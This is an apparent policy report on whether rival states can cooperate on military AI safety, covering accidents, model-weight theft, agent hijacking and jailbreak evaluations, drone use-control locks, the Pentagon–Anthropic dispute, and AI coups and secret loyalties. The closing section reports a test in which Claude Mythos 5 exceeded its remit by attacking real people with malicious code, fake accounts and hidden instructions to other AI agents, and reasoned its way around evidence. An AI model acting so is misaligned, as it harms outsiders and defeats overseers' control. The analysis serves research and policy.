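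Central Command has responded to Minab by tightening its targeting procedures and using AI more to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes may catch old entries, but some Central Command staff had already trusted software to do that, so the new checks need testing too.

### Safer weapons may also fight better

A serious objection to helping a rival with safety is that more reliable weapons are also more effective. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that poor reliability threatens military effectiveness through failures such as misidentified targets and friendly fire. A method that teaches a Chinese drone to stop mistaking fuel trucks for missile launchers would also help it find the launchers.

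The objection holds for better sensors and recognition, which a helper should be reluctant to share. It is weaker for measures that restrict when a weapon fires. Suppose narrower criteria for the Patriot had reduced the false targets from four to one but let one of the nine Iraqi missiles through. The coalition's pilots would have been safer and its air defence slightly worse. A longer wait before firing also weakens air defence, because the target may be a real missile, and expiry dates on targets slow down a campaign.

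A helper can offer restraints of this kind with less fear of strengthening its rival, but for the same reason the recipient may want them less than better sensors. The recipient is most likely to accept them where its own forces are at risk, as British and American pilots were in 2003. Friend-or-foe systems are a difficult case because they let commanders use aircraft and air defences in the same area, which makes the whole force more effective even though they don't make a missile more accurate. Any of these improvements could also encourage the recipient to deploy more weapons, as the models of risk compensation predict.

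Refusing to help also achieves little if the rival can soon solve the problem itself. The rival has a strong reason to try, because its own crews are usually the first to suffer.

### Gaps in the record

Secrecy affects even the best-documented cases. Central Command took more than 20 months to release a summary about Lieutenant White's death, and the summary did not explain why the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile. Public databases have gaps too. The AI Incident Database (2026), which collects reports of harm involving AI, added the capsized support boat a year after the accident.

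The Patriot is also unusual because the number of flights is public, so readers can judge whether two shoot-downs reflect an unreliable system or heavy air traffic. There is no comparable count of how often drone boats have sailed without trouble. For Maven, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports of roughly 1,000 suggested targets on the first day, but nobody outside the military knows how many of those were wrong.

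The Patriot's software in 2003 followed criteria that engineers had written, so investigators could read them and see that they were too broad. A neural network's criteria are much harder to read, and the network may fail in ways the older record does not include.

All six cases in the table involve American systems, because official inquiries in the United States sometimes become public and journalists pursue those that don't. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list deployed Russian AI weapons and publicly demonstrated Chinese ones, but few official accident reports on either country's systems are public. An American official who wants to know whether Chinese drones mostly endanger Chinese soldiers therefore has to guess from accidents involving American ones.

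## Theft and insiders: incidents and security assessments

A country has a stronger reason to help a rival prevent the theft of a weapon than to help it prevent most accidents. A thief may well use the weapon against that country, whereas an accident usually hurts whoever is nearest, often the weapon's owner. For this reason, the United States paid for fences in Pakistan and worked with Russian laboratories. With military AI, however, the government that would offer the help is often the most capable thief.

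### What thieves can take

An army's AI offers thieves several targets, which differ from a warhead in what the owner can notice and put right.

| Stolen item | What the thief gains | Would the owner notice? | What the owner can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead | One weapon, possibly locked | Yes, at the next inventory | Search for it and recapture it |
| Model weights | A working copy of the model | Perhaps never | Replace the model, though the thief keeps the copy |
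| Training data | Clues to what the army can recognize, and material for another model | Perhaps never | Collect new data |
| Command software | Message formats, targeting rules and flaws to exploit | Perhaps never | Fix the flaws and change the keys |
| Drone | One aircraft, with any model or keys on board | Usually, though it may look like a crash | Change the keys and update the other drones |

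Material accounting, one of the main methods that American laboratories demonstrated in Beijing in 1998, can reveal missing plutonium but not the copying of model weights, because the original file remains in place. The owner of the weights therefore has to watch for data leaving the building.

The size of the largest models makes this easier. They take up terabytes of storage, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). If a model fills two terabytes and the hardware around it can send out only one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days of continuous transmission, compared with less than six hours at a hundred megabytes per second. But a small model that recognizes vehicles from a drone might fill only 200 megabytes, which a thief could send out in under four minutes even at the slower rate. The drone also has to carry the model over enemy territory, so the army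 will probably lose a copy sooner or later, however well it guards its data centre.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and compiled 38 ways to steal model weights. They range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real targets. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

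RAND then proposed five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
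| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organizations, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, a programme against insider threats |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, occasional integrity tests of staff |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

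In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. But they generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger.

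RAND's framework needs some adjustment for armed forces because RAND had in mind companies that offer their models to customers over the internet. A military can cut its computers off from the internet more easily than a company can, but it has to send copies of its models to bases, ships and drones. RAND also left out poisoned training data and sabotage.

### Incidents and assessments since 2025

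The best-documented recent insider case involves technical know-how rather than model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information. Prosecutors said he took details of the hardware and software that Google uses to train large AI models. In August the judge threw out seven counts of economic espionage, leaving seven of trade-secret theft, because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Business Today (2026) reports a sentence of 12 months minus one day. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business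 network.

The engineer had worked at Google for three years when the thefts began, and a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him at the time. A background check at hiring would probably have found nothing, so an employer needs to keep evaluating its staff, as American nuclear rules require. The case also shows how hard it is to tell a greedy employee from a rival's agent. Even an 11-day trial did not produce enough evidence that he knew he was helping a government.

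RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the earlier framework to this kind of know-how and identifies 44 ways to steal it. Some secrets can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, so limits on the flow of data can't protect them.

Another way to obtain a model's abilities is distillation, training one model on another's answers. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies spread millions of requests across many accounts and platforms to avoid detection, and that Moonshot drew on 18 American models. The agencies believe China's leaders tacitly encourage the practice without directing it. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI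 models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the companies probably acted with the government's knowledge.

RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack routes, although distillation imitates a model without copying its weights. It is a much smaller danger to a targeting model on a closed military network, because an outsider cannot send that model millions of questions. The accusations are better evidence of how much Chinese companies want American capabilities than of how well they could break into a military system.

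Model weights themselves have also leaked. RAND cites incidents at Meta and Mistral, and considers that at least one of them put a leading model permanently beyond its developer's control. The public record probably misses the most serious thefts. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

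### How easily attackers can hijack DeepSeek's models

An attacker may also be able to turn a model against its user without stealing it. AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email, are particularly vulnerable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in data that an agent will read. An army's planning agent might find such an instruction in a captured document or an intelligence report.

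In September 2025 the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

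The centre also tested jailbreaking, in which the user words a request to get past the model's safeguards. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Jailbreaking matters more for public models, which a terrorist might ask for help with an attack. An army has more to fear from hijacking, because its enemies want to corrupt the information its AI agents read.

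These results are more than a year old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a newer Chinese model against 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, choosing the most effective for each task, and none succeeded. Software that tailored its attacks to the model needed more attempts than it did with other open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), but fewer than with closed American ones. The model still had weak safeguards against misuse and never refused any of ten tasks that involved writing software to exploit security flaws. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards.

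GLM-5.2 comes from a different company, so its results do not show that DeepSeek has improved. But they suggest that Chinese developers can make their agents harder to hijack without a formal offer of American help. The DeepSeek evaluation may itself have helped a little. The US Commerce Secretary presented it as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, but it also showed Chinese developers which weaknesses to fix, while the centre kept its detailed tests private.

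### When the rival is the likeliest thief

The United States feared that terrorists or smugglers would get a Russian warhead. It did not need to steal one itself, because it had thousands of its own, so better locks in Russia did very little harm to its interests.

American intelligence agencies would like to know which objects a Chinese targeting model confuses, how Chinese command software ranks targets and whether a Chinese planning agent is easy to hijack. With stolen weights, they could test all this at leisure. American experts who help China protect those weights make this intelligence work harder for their own government.

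The earlier formula for the helper's gain needs another term for this, the value of lost access, *a*:

*p·r·s − b − d − a > 0*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of terrorists or criminals stealing a Chinese model is 2% a year (*p*), and that the theft would do the United States 300 units of harm (*s*). The expected loss is then 6 units a year. Advice that brings China up to level 3 halves this risk, a benefit of 3 units. If the readiness effect and disclosure together do 0.5 units of harm and lost access does 1, the United States gains 1.5 units overall. Further advice that brings China up to level 4 removes 70% of the original risk, a benefit of 4.2 units. But if the readiness effect and disclosure now do 0.8 units of harm and lost access does 5, the United States ends up 1.6 units worse off than if it had given no advice. The extra protection at level 4 is aimed mostly at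 states, including the United States.

China would value level 4 for that reason, but it could hardly trust American help in reaching it. The attack routes RAND lists include deliberate backdoors in security products and suppliers with access to information. At level 5, RAND recommends that almost all hardware and software come from inside the organization or from an extremely reliable source, which rules out a rival. Chinese officials would also wonder why American intelligence agencies were offering to block their own access, and might conclude that the agencies had kept a secret way in.

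The line between levels 3 and 4 imperfectly separates shared enemies from rivals. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. Neither the United States nor China would want North Korean hackers to steal a Chinese drone planner. Level 3 might not stop them, and the measures that would stop them would also obstruct the Americans.

### Deterrence by sabotage

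Some strategists see a further reason to keep a rival's AI projects vulnerable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whose argument Delaney examines in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expect great powers to sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence alone, with cyberattacks on data centres or even missile strikes. Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and consider it the safest feasible path.

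Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, using China and the United States as the example. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone, which he considers about 70% likely. The second is that China will then carry out sabotage that delays American development by at least six months (60%), and the third is that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives a probability of about 25% that such deterrence will slow AI development.

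People who favour this standoff have a reason to oppose the strongest security, even for their own country's projects. Delaney lists "don't pursue cybersecurity level 5" among the policies they could support. Weaker security lets each side see what the other is doing and makes cyberattacks more effective, so neither needs to resort to missiles.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang nevertheless want governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. This is compatible with deterring rival governments, because a threat to destroy data centres can restrain a government that owns them but means little to a terrorist group with a stolen copy. RAND's security levels suggest how much protection would allow both. Level 3 should keep terrorists out, and even level 4 should stop only most of a state's standard operations. Any great power would make it a top priority to prevent a rival's superintelligence,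 so its best hackers might still get through. Protection against theft also differs from protection against sabotage. Limiting outgoing data slows a thief, for example, but doesn't stop an attack on a data centre's power supply.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. No clear event marks when an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack, so the leading state could advance in small steps. Defenders reply that an ambiguous threat can still deter, and that minor cyberattacks would show where the limits are. Critics also point out that a state could move its training into underground or widely scattered data centres. But that would take time, during which the rival might catch up. The most serious objection is that China may be too afraid of American retaliation to attack, especially with missiles.

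Theft could also remove the need for sabotage. If a state that is behind can keep stealing the leader's weights, it may never fall far enough behind to consider a strike. Poor security would then make war less likely, although a state with too few chips might not be able to make full use of the weights it stole.

All this applies much more to the race to build superintelligence than to a drone's targeting model, which nobody would risk a world war to delay by six months. For ordinary military AI, access to a rival's systems is valuable mainly for intelligence and wartime attacks, especially because inspectors have no good substitute for it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that inspectors could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by their neutron signatures, but no comparable measurement can establish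 what harm an AI system might do.

### Help against terrorists and disloyal insiders

Both governments want to keep terrorists, criminals and rogue employees away from military AI. The danger added by a theft depends on what is already freely available. RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published the weights. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. A terrorist group that stole a leading general-purpose model might therefore gain less than a year's head start over one that waited for a free download. Targeting models, command software and cryptographic keys have no free substitutes, so help with security would be most useful for protecting them.

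General standards are the easiest kind of help to offer. RAND's measures are public, and a Chinese officer can apply them without revealing how any network is laid out. The American government could add advice on which measures work best in practice. Site-specific advice is harder to offer because the adviser would need to know where the weights are, who can reach them and which defences are weak, the same information a spy would want.

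Personnel screening is also easy to share. It would mainly involve evaluating staff continually, limiting access to a few people and requiring more than one person to copy weights. Software can help by letting engineers use a model without letting them read the whole file. These measures make it harder for an employee to steal a model, but they cannot prevent an officer from misusing a system he is authorized to operate.

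Even advice on screening staff could harm the United States, since it may help China find American agents in its laboratories as well as terrorist sympathizers. The harm is probably small because China already looks hard for American spies. A bigger problem is that the advice that is safest to share may also be the least needed. RAND says that its lower-level measures for protecting know-how closely match industry practice, and that leading AI developers may already follow many of them. Small contractors and military units in the field may have more to learn.

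Rivals can also use each other's defensive tools without working together. After a break-in, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It ran the model on its own computers, so the attacker's data and the credentials it mentioned stayed there. An army could likewise download a rival's security software and run it on an isolated network to keep its data from leaking, though the software might have been built to overlook certain attacks.

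A warning about a theft would be harder to share. American intelligence might find stolen Chinese targeting software in a militia's hands before China knew anyone had copied it. A warning would let China change its keys and replace the model, but it could also reveal how the Americans were watching the militia, or that they knew the Chinese software well enough to recognize it.

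## Authorized use only: designs and proposals

Use control is meant to stop an authorized officer from attacking without orders. Most of the parts this requires for an AI weapon already exist, because banks and websites use the same cryptography to check where a message came from.

### How a weapon could check an order

The army with twelve drones and a disobedient colonel could start with a digital signature to make the drones attack only on headquarters' orders. Headquarters keeps a secret number, the private key, and every drone carries a matching public key. An officer writes an order naming the drones, the type of target, the area and the time, and a computer combines this text with the private key to produce the signature. The drone then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the text.

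If anyone changes a single character of the order, the check fails. Anyone who captures a drone finds only the public key, which can check signatures but can't produce them. Each order also has a serial number, so an enemy who records a genuine order can't send it again.

The signature proves that someone used the right key, but a colonel who holds the only key can still start an attack. The army can therefore divide the power to sign among several officers and require a minimum number of them to agree. The table assumes, for illustration, that headquarters can reach each officer 90% of the time, that each has a 1% chance of being willing to sign an unauthorized order, and that these chances are independent.

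| Signatures required | Chance that a proper order gets through | Chance that enough officers would sign an unauthorized order |
|---|---|---|
| One officer alone | 90% | 1 in 100 |
| Both of two officers | 81% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any three of five | 99.1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| All five | 59% | 1 in 10 billion |

Requiring two signatures, like putting two stronglinks in series, gives up some reliability for more control. Requiring three of five officers serves both halves of the always/never rule better than relying on one officer, because three must agree but the order can still go through if two are out of reach. But the officers' chances of being disloyal or killed are not really independent. Five friends from one regiment may join the same plot, and one missile may kill all five if they share a bunker.

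Someone could still rewire a captured drone to skip the signature check. A stronger design encrypts the software that operates the firing circuit, or the targeting model itself, so that it can't run without a key that a human enters before take-off. The drone doesn't store the key, just as a nuclear weapon doesn't store the pattern for its first stronglink, so a thief can't find the key inside.

The key has to be long, because a computer could try all one million six-digit codes in under a second. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about ten billion billion years. This protection ends once the crew unlocks the drone, because the decrypted software is then in its memory.

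The order can also limit when and where the drones may attack. An onboard clock is enough to make the order expire by locking the firing circuit again after, say, two hours, and an enemy can't prevent this by jamming. Location is harder to enforce because enemies often jam satellite navigation. The drone then has to estimate its position from its own motion, which becomes less accurate over time. If the error grows by two kilometres an hour, the drone may be three kilometres off after 90 minutes. To be safe, engineers would have to draw the boundary three kilometres inside the real one on every side, leaving only four kilometres of a valley ten kilometres wide.

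Headquarters can also cancel an attack after take-off by sending a signed recall that locks the firing circuit and brings the drones home. The recall needs as much protection as the attack order, since an enemy who forged one could ground the whole force.

### When jamming cuts the link

Armies want autonomous drones largely because jamming cuts the radio link that a remotely piloted drone needs. A drone with its own targeting model can keep attacking without that link, but the army can't recall it. The army therefore has to authorize the attack before launch, and the drone can't check later whether the order still stands.

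The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* explains two common terms for human supervision. A weapon with a human "in the loop" needs an operator to select and authorize specific targets. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated attack but does not have to approve it. When jammed, a drone that needs a human in the loop can't attack, but one with a human on the loop becomes fully autonomous in practice because its supervisor can no longer intervene.

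Engineers have to decide what a drone does when it receives no signal. If it attacks unless recalled, jamming can make it carry out an order that the government has withdrawn, which violates the requirement that a weapon never act without authorization. If it attacks only while it keeps receiving a signed signal to continue, an enemy can stop it by jamming that signal, which violates the requirement that a weapon always work when authorized.

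Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, the enemy jams 600 of them, and the government cancels 2% of the orders during the flight. If jammed drones attack by default, 12 of them carry out cancelled orders. If they stop by default, 588 valid missions fail. Stopping is better only if a wrongful strike is at least 49 times as bad as a failed mission. During ceasefire talks, the government might cancel 20% of the orders. Attacking by default would then cause 120 wrongful strikes, while stopping would cause 480 valid missions to fail, so stopping would be better if a wrongful strike were just four times as bad. An army could reasonably use different settings in a crisis and in open war.

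An order that expires sooner has less time to go out of date, but it must last long enough for the drones to reach their targets. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which is immune to radio jamming but limits how far they can fly.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) argued in its 2021 report that once a human authorizes an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon can complete the later steps by itself and humans remain accountable. But a commander can be held fully accountable afterwards for an attack that he could no longer stop.

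Older weapons have the same limitation. A permissive action link (PAL) does not check authorization again after it opens, and nobody can recall an artillery shell. But a shell lands within minutes where the gun crew aimed it, while a drone may search for hours. If the signed order is to attack missile launchers, the drone's model still has to identify the launchers, so the drone may burn fuel trucks by mistake even if the lock works perfectly.

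### Calls for a "PAL for AI"

American experts have suggested sharing such controls with rivals since at least 2019, when Imbrie and Kania wrote a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The brief assessed AI safety measures that the United States might pursue with China and Russia. A related CSET article cites PALs as a precedent and suggests that experts from the three countries explore "failsafe mechanisms or supervisory algorithms". Jason Matheny, then CSET's director, made a similar call in 2020.

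CSET proposed that the countries begin with shared definitions and unofficial talks, and exchange methods only if those went well. It also warned that the exchange could be one-sided. The proposal opens with the example of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia aimed to field by 2027, straying by mistake into another country's waters. That would be a malfunction, so the proposal, though named after PALs, was largely about preventing accidents. NSCAI's 2021 position implies something closer to a real PAL, with a human authorizing a whole mission rather than each shot.

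By January 2025 RAND was advising the United States to favour risk management and incident reporting over technical help. It gave the example of a common training method, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers and can teach the model American values or Chinese Communist Party ideology equally well. A use-control method that trains an AI planner to obey only authorized commanders would likewise work for any regime. RAND also thought the United States could learn from China, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

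No government seems to have published a working PAL for AI since these proposals. Armies probably already use some of the parts on their drones, but no public design combines them in an AI weapon built to fight under jamming. It is also unclear what the lock should attach to. On an armed drone it could go on the firing circuit, but software that recommends targets or breaks into networks has no such circuit. The model weights could be encrypted, but that helps only until someone copies the decrypted file.

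The United States has less to withhold than it had with nuclear locks, because digital signatures are in textbooks and Chinese engineers can build their own. Its most useful contribution would be advice on procedures. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* assesses cooperation by whether it advances dangerous capabilities, reveals sensitive information or provides opportunities for harm. Advice on how many officers should sign an order, or how soon it should expire, carries fairly little risk of any of these. Information about how a drone responds to jamming is much more sensitive, because a rival who knew that American drones turn back when jammed would know how to stop them.

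### Protection from one's own officers

Rulers may want use control more than any other kind of help, because a disobedient officer can use his weapons against them. China's weapons scientists cited splits in their own army when they asked for PALs. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially reluctant to hand important decisions to anyone or anything else. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch.

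AI makes this problem worse, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Until now, anyone seizing power by force has needed many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI that can do their work removes that obstacle. Suppose a plot needs 20 drone operators, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 12%. If a single operator can direct all the drones, the chance that the operator obeys is 90%.

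Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe secret loyalties, where the builder of an AI system trains it to serve him while it appears to serve the government. A coded lock does little to prevent this, because the system can wait to act until the government unlocks it for a legitimate mission. The government would have to inspect the model as well.

They are just as concerned about the ruler. A head of state whose AI forces obey only him could ignore courts and elections without his generals' consent. They therefore want military AI to obey the law and several people to share control of it. Whether a three-of-five lock achieves this depends on who holds the keys, because a ruler who appoints all five officers and can dismiss them at will effectively controls the lock alone.

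This is a serious objection to helping a repressive government. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. The disobedience that alarmed China's weapons scientists gave the protesters some protection, though not enough. CSET insisted that talks with China address its use of AI for censorship and surveillance, including facial recognition aimed at Uighurs.

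The objection is stronger for central command systems than for locks. A lock prevents an officer from attacking without permission, but it can't make him attack when he refuses. A central command system is more dangerous to protesters because it lets the ruler direct armed drones himself, without needing an officer like General Xu to obey. A helper could share methods for locks and refuse to help with central command, though the recipient might combine the locks with its own command system. Comparing only the two governments' gains also leaves out the recipient's citizens, who could be worse off even when both governments benefit.

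Central control may also invite an attack on the leadership. If only the ruler can release the weapons, an enemy can disarm the country by killing him or cutting his communications. The ruler may respond by releasing the weapons early in a crisis or by arranging for others to release them if he dies. Both responses loosen control when a mistake would be most dangerous. The Soviet Union prepared for the loss of its leaders by building Perimeter, a system that would let officers in a bunker launch its missiles after an attack had destroyed the leadership.

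A helper that plans to attack its rival's command posts in a war would benefit from this weakness, and the rival will suspect it of planning this. Keeping the keys at several sites makes an attack on the leadership less attractive but requires trusting more officers.

### The Pentagon and its AI supplier

Pakistan's fear of a hidden switch in American locks now has a U.S. counterpart in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute's history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

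American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. A few days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, justified this in a memo warning that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model could contain backdoors.

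Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company says it has no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon has deployed. The government did not dispute before Judge Lin that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down such a model. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before use. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed them. In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism.

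In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

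On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it.

An army can defeat a supplier's remote switch by running the model on an isolated network, but isolation does not remove refusals that the developer has trained into the model, because they are part of the weights. The army has to find them by testing or ask the developer for a different version. In 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

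Michael also said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. Such a requirement would have given a private company something close to a release code. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage policies. Anthropic saw the limits as a way to keep an unreliable system from being used to kill, which is the "never" half of the always/never rule. The Pentagon was defending the "always" half and its right to decide what counts as a proper order.

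The dispute is weaker evidence of fear of sabotage than Michael's memo suggests. The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after designating it, and Lin concluded that officials mainly wanted to make an example of the company. But the dispute shows how strongly an army may resist limits set by others, even by a domestic company with a top-secret facility clearance. A Chinese general would also have to worry that an American-trained safeguard might refuse his orders only in a war with the United States.

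A lock is easier to trust than a model, because the recipient can build it from a published design and create its own keys. The United States protects its own classified information with an encryption method that two Belgians designed, which it adopted after cryptographers around the world had spent years trying to break it. A published design can still contain a hidden weakness. In 2006 the American standards agency approved a random number generator in which the National Security Agency may have hidden a way to predict the output. Outside researchers pointed out the weakness the following year because they could read the design, although the standards agency did not withdraw it until 2014. Publishing a model's weights gives much less reassurance, because nobody can yet reliably find a hidden trigger by reading them.

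## Misalignment: experiments and test incidents

Nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights what it will do, even when no supplier has tampered with it. This problem is behind loss of control through misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what it was validly ordered to do, although nothing has broken and nobody has stolen it. The planner that hunted fuel trucks instead of missile launchers is an example.

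Use control depends on the weapon and its user being separate. A lock stops a disobedient officer because he doesn't have the code. But once headquarters unlocks an AI weapon for an authorized mission, the software makes many of the decisions that follow. If it then pursues a goal other than that mission, the weapon has in effect become an unauthorized user that the lock can no longer stop.

There seems to be no public record of a fielded weapon failing in this way. The evidence comes from experiments on AI models and from a few tests that went wrong.

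### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a hacking exercise in which several models each had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs, an AI agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the internet. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 by Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

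In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack by trying to slip malicious code into software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to hijack other AI coding assistants with a hidden instruction. The maintainer was not involved in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

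There is a fairly innocent explanation. The institute deliberately left internet access on and turned off the safeguards against hacking. Nobody had told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Mythos 5 also called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it mistook real people for simulated ones, the case would resemble a drone's sensor error more than misalignment.

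Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, an AI agent regularly condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the original run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and added evidence to its summary that the maintainer and the internet were real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program imitating the internet, or asked it directly about the target.

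After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even after 16 additions. The researchers then added a section that said not to attack, and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A mistake about the target therefore explains the behaviour poorly. Järviniemi and his co-authors think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it carry on. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human who used such an assistant would have had the same file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Carelessness should have produced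 some errors in the other direction.

The researchers suspect that training rewarded the model too strongly for completing tasks, but they had little information about that training and call their evidence indirect.

The result complicates testing for an army, because asking a system questions is one of the easiest ways to test it. An AI planner could answer every question about the law of war correctly and still choose targets that the law prohibits.

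### Eight models in 100 scenarios

To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, the same researchers tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 100 simulated hacking exercises. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and read its written reasoning to see why it stopped when it did.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
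|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

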